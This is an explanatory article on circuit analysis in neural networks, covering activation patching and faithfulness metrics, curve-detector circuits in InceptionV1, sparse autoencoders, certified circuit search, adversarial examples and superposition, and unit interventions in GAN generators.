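# Circuit analysis of image generators and adversarially trained networks

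## What a circuit is and how image generators work

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining a trained neural network by finding the parts that carry out one particular task, such as recognising a dog's head or drawing a tree. Training sets the network's millions or billions of weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good, but it doesn't reveal how the finished network works. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Most recent work in that field concerns language models.

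The two broad kinds of image network are classifiers, which take an image and return a label, and generators, which produce an image from random numbers and often a text prompt. Circuit work began with classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, using examples from a classifier named InceptionV1, and argued that the connections between neurons form algorithms a person can read.

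### Nodes, edges and circuits

A network's computation is a graph whose nodes are the network's components and whose edges are the connections between them. Each component transforms numbers from earlier components and passes the result on. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and some of the edges between them) that accounts for a stated behaviour. Olah and colleagues put features of the image at the nodes and the network's weights on the edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives nearly the same definition for transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an edge standing for any flow of information between two nodes.

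A circuit for drawing trees is defined relative to a stated set of pictures and a stated measure of how much tree they contain. Changing either one may change the circuit.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a node. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a node is usually a unit, meaning one channel of a layer, whose activations form a map over image positions. In a transformer it is often an attention head (explained below) or a whole layer block. A finer option is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set, and to use those features as nodes. This can help because single neurons can be hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues point out that if two neurons with five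 meanings each connect, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle. Neurons can still be useful nodes, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons of an eight-billion-parameter language model were enough to account almost completely for how it matches verbs to subjects.

### Ablation and activation patching

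Ablating a component means removing its contribution and seeing what the output loses. The crudest way is to set its activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside most networks, and if a component never outputs zero in normal use, the later layers receive an off-distribution activation, one that never occurred in training. The resulting damage may come from this unusual input and have little to do with the component's job. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is gentler. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the average removes only what varies from input to input and keeps what is constant. If a unit's activation is averaged over a thousand street scenes, the network still gets "street scene" from it, but nothing about the particular street.

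Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, then replaces a component's activation in one run with the same component's activation from the other. The run that shows the behaviour is called the clean run, and the one that does not is called the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of inputs determines what the experiment can find. In a language model, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of one sentence locates those that handle the language.

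Here is an invented example with a generator. The clean run draws a street with 400 pixels of tree. The corrupted run draws a similar street with 40. The researcher copies one unit's activation map from the clean run into the corrupted run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and counts 310 tree pixels in the result. The share of the effect that the unit restores is

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{310-40}{400-40}=\frac{270}{360}=75\%.$$

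The formula can be used on any model, not only those for images or text, as long as the output has been reduced to a single number. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the same score to a model that predicts a number from a table of data. Reducing a picture to one number is difficult because a measure such as the count of tree pixels ignores everything else in the scene.

Although this unit scores 75%, other units can score more than 25%, because two units that do the same job could each restore 100%. A late unit in the clean run has also already received everything that the earlier layers computed, so patching it carries over their results too. Its score therefore doesn't show that the unit alone determines where trees should go. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%, as Barez and colleagues warn. A patched image with 450 tree pixels would score 114%,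 and one with 20 would score about −6%. If the clean and corrupted images had nearly the same number of tree pixels, dividing by the small difference could produce extreme scores.

Researchers can test whether the network needs the unit by patching in the opposite direction, copying the unit's corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose the count drops only from 400 to 380. The unit was sufficient to bring back most of the trees, but the network hardly needs it, presumably because other units can draw them as well. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), restoring one has an effect and breaking one has none. If both are required (an AND gate), breaking one has an effect and restoring one has none. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss parts of some circuits. Real networks also have backup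 components, which complicate the results by becoming active when the main one fails. In one language-model study, they made up for about 70% of the loss, so an important component looked less than a third as important as it was.

### Faithfulness

Patching one component at a time is good for finding candidates. Testing a whole proposed circuit takes a different experiment, in which everything outside the circuit is ablated at once. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the proposed circuit works normally. Write $m$ for the measured behaviour, $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ for the model with every component ablated. Arora and colleagues average over many inputs and compute

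$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full generator draws 400 tree pixels on average, the fully ablated generator draws 40, and the generator with only a twelve-unit circuit intact draws 328. The circuit's faithfulness is (328 − 40)/(400 − 40), or 80%. The completeness test ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. If 76 tree pixels remain, then (76 − 40)/(400 − 40), or 10%, of the behaviour does not depend on the circuit. A perfect circuit would score 100% on faithfulness and 0% on the completeness test. Few circuits come close to these scores. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

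A faithfulness score also depends heavily on how the experimenter did the ablating. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or single edges, and whether to target the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven well-known language-model studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits twice, first keeping only the edges that the search had selected and then keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes. Accuracy was as much as 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Papers also differ in how they average. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, computes the ratio for every prompt and then averages the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to any prompt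 where the two reference values are close together. Circuits that two papers report as 80% faithful may therefore not be equally good.

### Three strengths of claim

Papers about the insides of networks use verbs such as "encodes", "controls" and "computes" rather freely. Behind them are claims of three different strengths.

The weakest claim is that a unit correlates with a concept. For example, a unit might be highly active over the trees in many images. Researchers can find this correlation by comparing activation maps with labelled images, without intervening on the network, but the comparison doesn't show whether the generator uses that unit to draw trees.

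A stronger claim is that a component causally affects the concept. In the example above, ablating the unit removes trees, and patching it restores them. This shows what the network does, but not how it computes the unit's activation or what later layers do with it.

The strongest claim is that a traced path of components computes the concept. The path should be called a circuit only if the researcher has identified several components, tested the connections between them, and can say what each component contributes. The connections need a separate test because different wirings can give identical results when components are patched one by one. For example, component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such cases. The experimenter changes only what A sends to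 one chosen component.

In a pilot study reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers in the field and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the method supports. They attributed the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to bad findings. Their own scale also starts with correlation and intervention, but its top rung concerns counterfactuals, meaning what a particular output would have been if a particular activation had been different. A circuit found by ablation is on the intervention rung, the same as a single ablated unit, because other sets of components might also produce the behaviour. A traced path gives a much more detailed causal account than a single unit does, but it doesn't rule out other accounts.

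### How three kinds of generator make an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes an image in a single pass. The generator takes a list of random numbers, often 512 of them, and its layers turn the list into a small grid of activations and then into larger and larger grids, until the last layer gives the colours of the pixels. During training, a second network, the discriminator, receives both real photographs and generated images and scores how real each one looks. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell real images from generated ones and updating the generator so that its images score as more real. The generator never receives a photograph, and information about the training data reaches it only through the discriminator, which engineers usually discard after training.

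A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that train together. The encoder compresses an image into a short description made of numbers, giving a mean and a spread for each number instead of a single value. The training procedure picks a random point within those ranges, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. The loss penalises both differences between the original and rebuilt images and descriptions that stray far from a standard bell curve. Because of the second penalty, random numbers drawn from a bell curve make plausible descriptions, which the decoder can turn into new images. Many larger systems also use these autoencoders to translate between pixels and a compressed version of the picture.

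A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. For training, engineers take an image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. The network receives the mixture and the value of $t$, and learns to predict the noise. To make a picture, the system begins with random noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats, often for 20 to 50 rounds. Each pass is a denoising step. Some newer models predict a direction from noise towards image in place of the noise itself, but the loop is the same. For circuit analysis the loop is a nuisance. The same weights run at every step, so a component has as many chances to affect the picture as there are steps, and an experimenter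 has to say when to intervene as well as where. A model with 1,000 attention heads and 50 steps offers 50,000 places to patch.

### Attention heads, and how text reaches the picture

Many diffusion models contain attention heads, and in a diffusion transformer, where the denoising network is itself a transformer, they are among the main components. The model represents small patches of the image as tokens, each a long list of numbers, and the words of the prompt as tokens too. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query from each token that is to receive information, and a key and a value from each token that might supply some. The match between a query and a key gives a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

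$$\text{weights}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\text{query}\cdot\text{keys}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. If a patch has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three words, the weights come to 0.79 for the first word and roughly 0.1 for each of the others. The head then adds up the words' values in those proportions and writes the result into the patch's token. A head therefore does two separable things: queries and keys settle where information comes from, and values settle what gets copied.

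A heat map of the attention weights over the image gives only correlational evidence when used alone. A large weight shows that a head copied something from a word, but not whether the copied material affected the picture, which is a causal question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that attention patterns can often mislead.

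Text influences the image through one of two kinds of attention. In cross-attention, which the original Stable Diffusion uses, queries come from image tokens, while keys and values come from text tokens. Information moves only from text to image, and the text tokens remain as a separate text encoder produced them. In joint attention, which Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image use, text and image tokens share one sequence, and every token can attend to every other. Text tokens then change from layer to layer and can pick up information from the image, so a circuit from a word to an image patch may pass through the tokens of other words.

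### Two meanings of "adversarial"

GAN training is adversarial because two networks train against each other. Adversarial-example training is a different procedure, and it applies mostly to classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In adversarial-example training, engineers produce such inputs throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they search for the small change $\delta$ that hurts the classifier most, then adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce the harm:

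$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error and $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. Both procedures set a minimisation against a maximisation, hence the shared name. But the opponent in adversarial-example training is a search over pixels, which has no weights of its own and learns nothing. A GAN's discriminator is a whole network that changes along with the generator, and it may leave its mark on what the generator learns. "Adversarially trained network" could mean either, and papers do not always say which.

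### Why researchers look beyond language models

Sharkey and colleagues observed that the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered only convolutional image models and BERT- and GPT-style text models. They left open both whether the methods work on other designs, including diffusion models, and whether the conclusions hold there. Barez and colleagues still describe the mechanistic understanding of diffusion models as lacking.

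Neel Nanda, a language-model researcher, gave an earlier statement of the case for image work in *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of two hundred open problems in the field. Nanda asked how specific reverse engineering is to one architecture, and how much effort would be wasted if developers moved to a new one. Nanda also asked whether circuits are universal or random and particular to each model, whether interpreting one model makes the next much easier, and which techniques might generalise. Nanda guessed that, other things being equal, extra effort should go to language models. The argument for studying image models was that they make a good test. InceptionV1 has continuous inputs and no attention heads, and it labels images where a language model generates text, so whatever holds in both is less likely to be an accident of one design.

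The doubts about methods were practical, because changing exactly one thing in a photograph is much harder than swapping one name in a sentence. *200 COP in MI* lists even "does activation patching work on inception?" as an open problem. Generators are easier to experiment on because their inputs are random numbers and prompts. An experimenter can keep the starting noise fixed and change one word of the prompt, although the whole picture may change as a result.

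Whether circuits recur across models is harder to settle. Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, but labelled the claim speculative. A mismatch between circuits extracted from two models may be only weak evidence against it. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. Yet the edges found only for one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If circuits for one task in one model can differ this much in structure and still do the same thing, then comparing circuits between a GAN and a diffusion model requires testing what they do, not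 just comparing their diagrams.

*200 COP in MI* asks whether different circuits in a diffusion model become active at different noise levels. If so, a single model might need one explanation for its early steps and another for its late ones. This question doesn't arise for generators that produce an image in one pass.

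## Circuits in image classifiers, and the effect of training on adversarial examples

The best-understood circuit in InceptionV1 detects curves. Training rewarded the network only for labeling photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles, and never directly for detecting curves. Yet ten units in an early layer, mixed3b, respond to curved lines and edges, each to curves at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to understand these units in a week but spent months on them, as they report in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

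They first tested what the units respond to by adjusting the pixels of an image to make a unit as active as possible. The result was always a curve. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without seeing how active one particular unit had been on each. That unit is active on only about 11% of image pieces. Its strongest activations nearly always come from curves, but many of the weak ones come from pieces with no obvious curve. Clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total when weighted by how much each level of activity adds to the unit's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they did find faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. Simple drawings gave cleaner results. The right drawn curve raised activation up to 24 standard deviations above average, and as a curve turned, one unit's response faded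 while its neighbour's grew.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

These experiments establish what the units respond to. To find the circuit, the researchers had to look at the weights that produce the response. At each image position $p$, a unit in a convolutional layer computes

$$z(p)=b+\sum_{c}\sum_{\Delta}w_c(\Delta)\,a_c(p+\Delta),$$

where $c$ runs over the units of the layer before, $a_c$ is the activation of one of them, $\Delta$ runs over the positions in a small window, and $b$ is a constant. A function named ReLU then sets negative results to zero. For the curve detectors the window is five positions wide and five high, so the weights from any one earlier unit form a 5×5 grid, which a researcher can look at as a tiny picture. The picture means little unless the researcher already knows what the earlier unit responds to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*,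 therefore gave the order of work as neurons first, weights second.

The layer before mixed3b contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues plotted the grid of weights that connects one of these simpler detectors to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights lay along an arc shaped like the curve, and those around it were close to zero or slightly negative. The full detector thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five positions on the arc have weights of 0.4 for the matching early detector and −0.3 for the opposing one, and that an active detector outputs 1. A matching curve then contributes +2, while a curve that bends the other way contributes −1.5, which ReLU turns into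 zero.

When two full curve detectors differ in orientation, for example by 45 degrees, the arcs of positive weights in their grids differ by about the same angle, so a researcher who understands one detector largely understands them all. Later layers combine the curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

This account is slightly simplified. In InceptionV1, the path between the two detectors passes through an intermediate step that reduces many channels to a few. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of that step, which leaves out the ReLU between them. They also left a long tail of small weights unexplained.

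They read other circuits in the same way, including one that spans four layers and recognises dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and units at the end that respond to both. Olah reported that removing a related detector, for a right-facing head and neck, made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

### Writing the weights by hand

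The researchers could test whether they had understood the algorithm by writing it themselves. Olah described a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from simple detectors to curve detectors without copying any learned weight. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, compared the handmade detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations and found that their responses were approximately the same. When the handmade neurons were inserted in place of the learned circuit, which has around 50,000 parameters, InceptionV1 recovered most of its original performance.

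This is a harder test than the faithfulness score from the previous section. When an experimenter ablates everything outside a circuit, the circuit keeps its learned weights, including any parts nobody understands. Handmade weights contain only what the researchers put there, so the performance they restore measures how well the researchers understood the circuit. The test still can't prove that the network uses exactly this algorithm, because two different sets of weights may respond to curves almost identically. It is also very slow. By Olah's count, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

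### Curve detectors that the neurons seemed to lack

*Curve Detectors* showed that the ten curve detectors cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. To explain the gaps, it proposed that other units, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, help fill them.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing angles in combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $x$ at an image position as

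$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction (a particular mixture of neurons), $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, sampling ten positions from each ImageNet photograph until the total reached five billion activations. For mixed3b the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to drawn curves at angles where no neuron did.

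One of the double-curve units mostly split into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each of the unit's angles, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened, which supports this explanation.

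Gorton presented these results as examples and did not test them systematically. They are evidence that the new detectors are better nodes for a circuit, but Gorton did not trace the weights that produce them, so the circuit's edges are still unknown. The autoencoder for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches in InceptionV1. In a later experiment on all branches together, even the feature most concentrated on that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so an autoencoder restricted to one branch misses part of many features.

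### Automating the search

Spending months on every ten units of a large network is impractical, so later researchers have tried to find circuits automatically. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) start from a few example images of a concept. They score the connection between two neurons by multiplying activations by gradients, the rates at which later values change as earlier ones do. They then refine the scores layer by layer to produce one circuit for whatever the examples share.

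Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, wanted several circuits for a single image, one for each concept in it. Their method starts from units whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1% across all sample images. It sets one such unit to zero and records how far each unit in the next layer falls:

$$\tilde S=\max\big(0,\ \text{activation before}-\text{activation after}\big).$$

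Dividing this by the total over the next layer gives the neuron sensitivity score. A second score, semantic flow, measures the overlap between the images that most activate each of the two units. If the units share four of their top ten images, the score is 0.4. The method adds a connection to the circuit only if both scores pass a threshold, then continues the search from each newly added unit until it finds no more connections.

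The method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, a widely used classifier, for a photograph of a scoreboard. Kwon and colleagues interpreted three of them as sky, flags and a clock. They applied the method to five classifiers, including a vision transformer, which works on image patches.

The sensitivity score comes from an intervention, so it is causal evidence about a connection, while the semantic score is only a correlation between two sets of images. The formula counts negative results as zero, so it discards any connection through which one unit reduces another's activation. In the curve circuit, for example, opposing curves inhibit a detector at every point along the arc, and a search with this score would find only the excitatory half of the algorithm. The method also ablates units one at a time, so it can overlook a pair in which each unit compensates when the other is removed.

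### Circuits with a guarantee

All these searches test a circuit on a limited set of images, with one way of ablating the rest of the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the circuit would still match the network if the images or the ablation changed slightly. They used a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a continuous region, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried.

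Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the network with only circuit $C$ working normally. A circuit is robust to patching, by their definition, if

$$\|f_C(x\mid\text{rest}=\alpha)-f_G(x)\|\le\delta$$

for every reference image $x$ and every set of activations $\alpha$ that the rest of the network could produce on any image in the chosen region. To prove it, the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. The search itself is simple. It starts with the whole network, tries to remove one component at a time, and keeps each removal that leaves the bound intact.

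For comparison, they ran the same search with the usual shortcuts, setting the removed components to zero or to their average value and checking only sampled images. They then applied the strict test to the resulting circuits. This table shows the share that passed.

| Images | Zero patching | Mean patching | Certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
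| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the circuits that looked faithful under zero patching stopped matching the network under some other realistic patch. Mean patching did worse than zero patching, although averages usually disrupt the network less than zeros do. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, averaging 66 convolutional filters against 65 for zero patching and 64 for mean patching. But a certified search on CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a half, against a tenth of a second for the other methods. Hadad and colleagues tested small networks and acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

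They also worked out what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible, and their toy example shows that ablating one component at a time can make unnecessary components appear necessary. The toy network combines its components by exclusive-or, an operation in which two equal inputs cancel out. Three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the correct answer is $x_2$. Removing any one of them gives a wrong answer, so all three appear necessary. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the answer correct, because they cancel each other. Another component outputs the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which also gives $x_2$ when combined with a single copy of $x_1$. Two circuits can therefore be perfectly faithful and contain no unnecessary components, yet have no component in common.

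A guarantee of this kind covers whether a circuit agrees with its network, not what any filter detects. The curve work, by contrast, provides a readable algorithm but no proof that it holds for every image.

Some circuits found in larger models don't work alone. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) extracted circuits from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and ablated everything outside them. The output was close to that of a model with everything ablated, and no better than with a random set of features of the same size. When the random set replaced the circuit, performance stayed near that level no matter how many of the other features the experimenters restored. The circuit's features therefore seem necessary but far from sufficient. However, the experimenters ablated features with strong random noise, which may have pushed the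 model into off-distribution activations and made the circuit look weaker than it is.

### Neurons or sparse features as nodes

The curve circuit can use neurons as its nodes because the curve neurons respond unusually cleanly to curves. Neurons elsewhere in a network can be harder to interpret. In a later layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car detector that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers named this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, provided that the features rarely occur together. A circuit diagram with neurons as nodes would correctly show the car detector connecting to dog detectors, but it would be a confusing explanation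 of how the network processes cars.

Sparse features are meant to undo this mixing, and the missing curve detectors that Gorton found are evidence that they can. Their drawback is that they belong to a second, separately trained network, whereas neurons and the weights between them are part of the classifier itself. The number and sharpness of the features depend on the second network's size and sparsity penalty, as the double-curve feature showed.

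Two reports from late 2026 support using individual neurons as units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, the first author of both curve papers and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most individual neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The evidence in both reports comes from language models. Counting positive and negative activations separately would make no difference in InceptionV1, where ReLU removes the negative activations before they reach the next layer.

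Anthropic's finding is also compatible with the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. A neuron that responds to cat faces in one photograph and car fronts in another seldom has to signal both at once. Such a neuron may be a good node in a circuit that explains one image or one narrow task, because only one of its meanings is relevant there. This may be partly why Arora and colleagues could explain verb agreement with about 200 neurons. Mixed neurons become a problem when a researcher wants to read the weights as an algorithm for all images, as in the curve work, because each weight then serves every meaning of the two neurons it connects.

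*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) disputes both choices, using the curve detectors as its example. The orientation of a curve varies continuously around a circle. Ten neurons divide that circle into ten overlapping pieces and an autoencoder divides it into more, but the pieces all belong to one structure. The paper trains a different kind of autoencoder, whose basic elements are blocks of several dimensions instead of single directions. One block is active for curves of every orientation, and the position within the block gives the orientation.

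The block also explained why some curve-related neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Representing an angle $\theta$ by $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ gives opposite curves opposite values, but the block also contained a component that behaves like $(\cos 2\theta,\sin 2\theta)$, which is identical for $\theta$ and $\theta+180°$. These neurons take input from that component. If this picture is right, there is no correct number of curve detectors, and Gorton's additional ones divide the same circle more finely. Whether a block makes a better node for a circuit remains open, since someone would still have to trace how earlier blocks produce it.

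### What adversarial attacks change inside a classifier

*Curve Detectors* reported that barely perceptible changes in the angle or curvature of a drawn curve could move a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations, and that units as early as the network's second layer were sensitive in the same way. It predicted that changes to arbitrary pixels would disturb activations even more.

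Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied how adversarial attacks affect units inside a classifier that labels scenes, such as ski resorts and bedrooms. They ablated units and measured the loss of accuracy for each class to find the units that mattered most to it. When they altered images so that the classifier gave the wrong label, the attack weakened the units important to the true class and strengthened those important to the false class. The ablations are causal evidence that the units matter, but the changes during an attack are only a correlation. An experimenter could test whether the attack works through these units by patching their original activations back into the attacked run and checking whether the correct label returns. This would be easier to measure than a change in a generated picture, because the classifier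 gives each class a single score. Even a positive result would identify only a set of important units, not the connections between them that a circuit needs.

In the one use of automated circuits in this area, Rajaram and colleagues reported that editing the circuits they found could defend large pretrained models against attacks. The models were ordinary classifiers, modified after training.

Adversarial-example training changes the weights themselves, and Olah's 2020 talk listed its effect on features and circuits among the open questions. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis (2025) proposed a partial answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their hypothesis is that classifiers are easy to fool largely because their features share neurons. When features overlap, a network that reads the strength of feature $i$ along its direction $d_i$ (taken here to have length one)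 gets

$$f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,f_j.$$

The sum is interference from all the other features. It is normally small, because few features are present at a time and their overlaps partly cancel. An attacker can change the pixels so that the overlaps add up instead. If 200 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and the change shifts each of them by only 0.05 in the direction that raises the reading for "dog", that reading rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as it would if a dog had been added to the image.

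Gorton and Lewis tested the hypothesis in both directions in toy models, where the true features are known. Changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the model was, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of training on superposition, and again found a reduction. This evidence is less direct because the true features of a real classifier are unknown, so the amount of superposition has to be estimated.

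If the result holds up, neurons should be better nodes in robustly trained classifiers than in ordinary ones, and the circuits should be easier to read. But Gorton and Lewis compared how features share neurons, and did not trace a circuit in either kind of classifier. A direct comparison would trace one behaviour, such as curve detection, through two networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one on adversarial examples. It could also answer a small question from *Curve Detectors*, which found that curve units respond slightly to short lines sticking out from the curve like the teeth of a comb, but left open whether this would persist in a robust model. If the response disappeared, it would more likely be a by-product of ordinary training than something the classifier needs to find curves.

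## Units that draw objects in a GAN generator

A generator's units activate before the image exists, unlike a classifier's, which respond to a finished image. A unit that is active where a lamp will appear is therefore part of the computation that draws the lamp. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic causal study of such units. It used Progressive GANs, which are trained on tiny images first and then on larger ones. Each generator made one type of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. In a version that makes images 256 pixels wide, the fourth layer has 512 units, each with an 8×8 activation map, so each position in a map corresponds roughly to a 32×32-pixel square of the image.

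The later layers compute the picture from this layer's activations alone, so the activations must contain whatever determines whether a tree appears. Bau and colleagues asked how the layer stores that information, and in particular whether trees depend mainly on a few units.

### Matching units to objects

They first looked for correlations. A segmentation model, which is a separate network that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, marks the trees in a generated image. The researchers enlarge a unit's activation map to the size of the image and keep the positions where the activation exceeds a threshold. The overlap score, named intersection over union (IoU), is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

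$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\big|}.$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, $s_c(x)$ is the mask for object $c$ in image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over the generator's random inputs. If trees cover 400 pixels, the unit's mask covers 350, and they overlap on 250, the score is 250/(400 + 350 − 250), or 0.5. The researchers set the threshold separately for each unit and object, choosing the value that makes the two masks most informative about each other.

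One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In that layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a layer of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas. When comparing generators of different scenes, Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and it labelled more than 75% of pixels correctly. At an IoU of 0.05, the overlap is only a twentieth of the combined area, so some of these matches may be quite loose.

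The matches were concentrated in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, which has 14 internal layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, only two that tended to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 on the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Bau and colleagues (2020), who also examined attacks on a scene classifier, found a similar peak in the fifth layer of a kitchen generator, which had 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. The classifier had most of its object units in its last convolutional layer. In generators, the number of concepts with matching units grew during training and was higher when the discriminator received extra statistics about each batch of images.

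### Forcing units on and off

A unit can match trees without helping to draw them, so Bau and colleagues intervened. To ablate a set of units they set its activations to zero. To insert the set at chosen positions they set each unit to a constant, its average activation where the object is normally present. The average causal effect of a set $U$ on object $c$ is the difference between the two:

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big],$$

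where $P$ stands for the positions at which they intervene. They then divide by how common the object is in normal images, so that doors and trees can be compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the tested area is tree with the units on and 6% with the units off, and that trees normally cover 12%. The effect is (0.30 − 0.06)/0.12, or 2.

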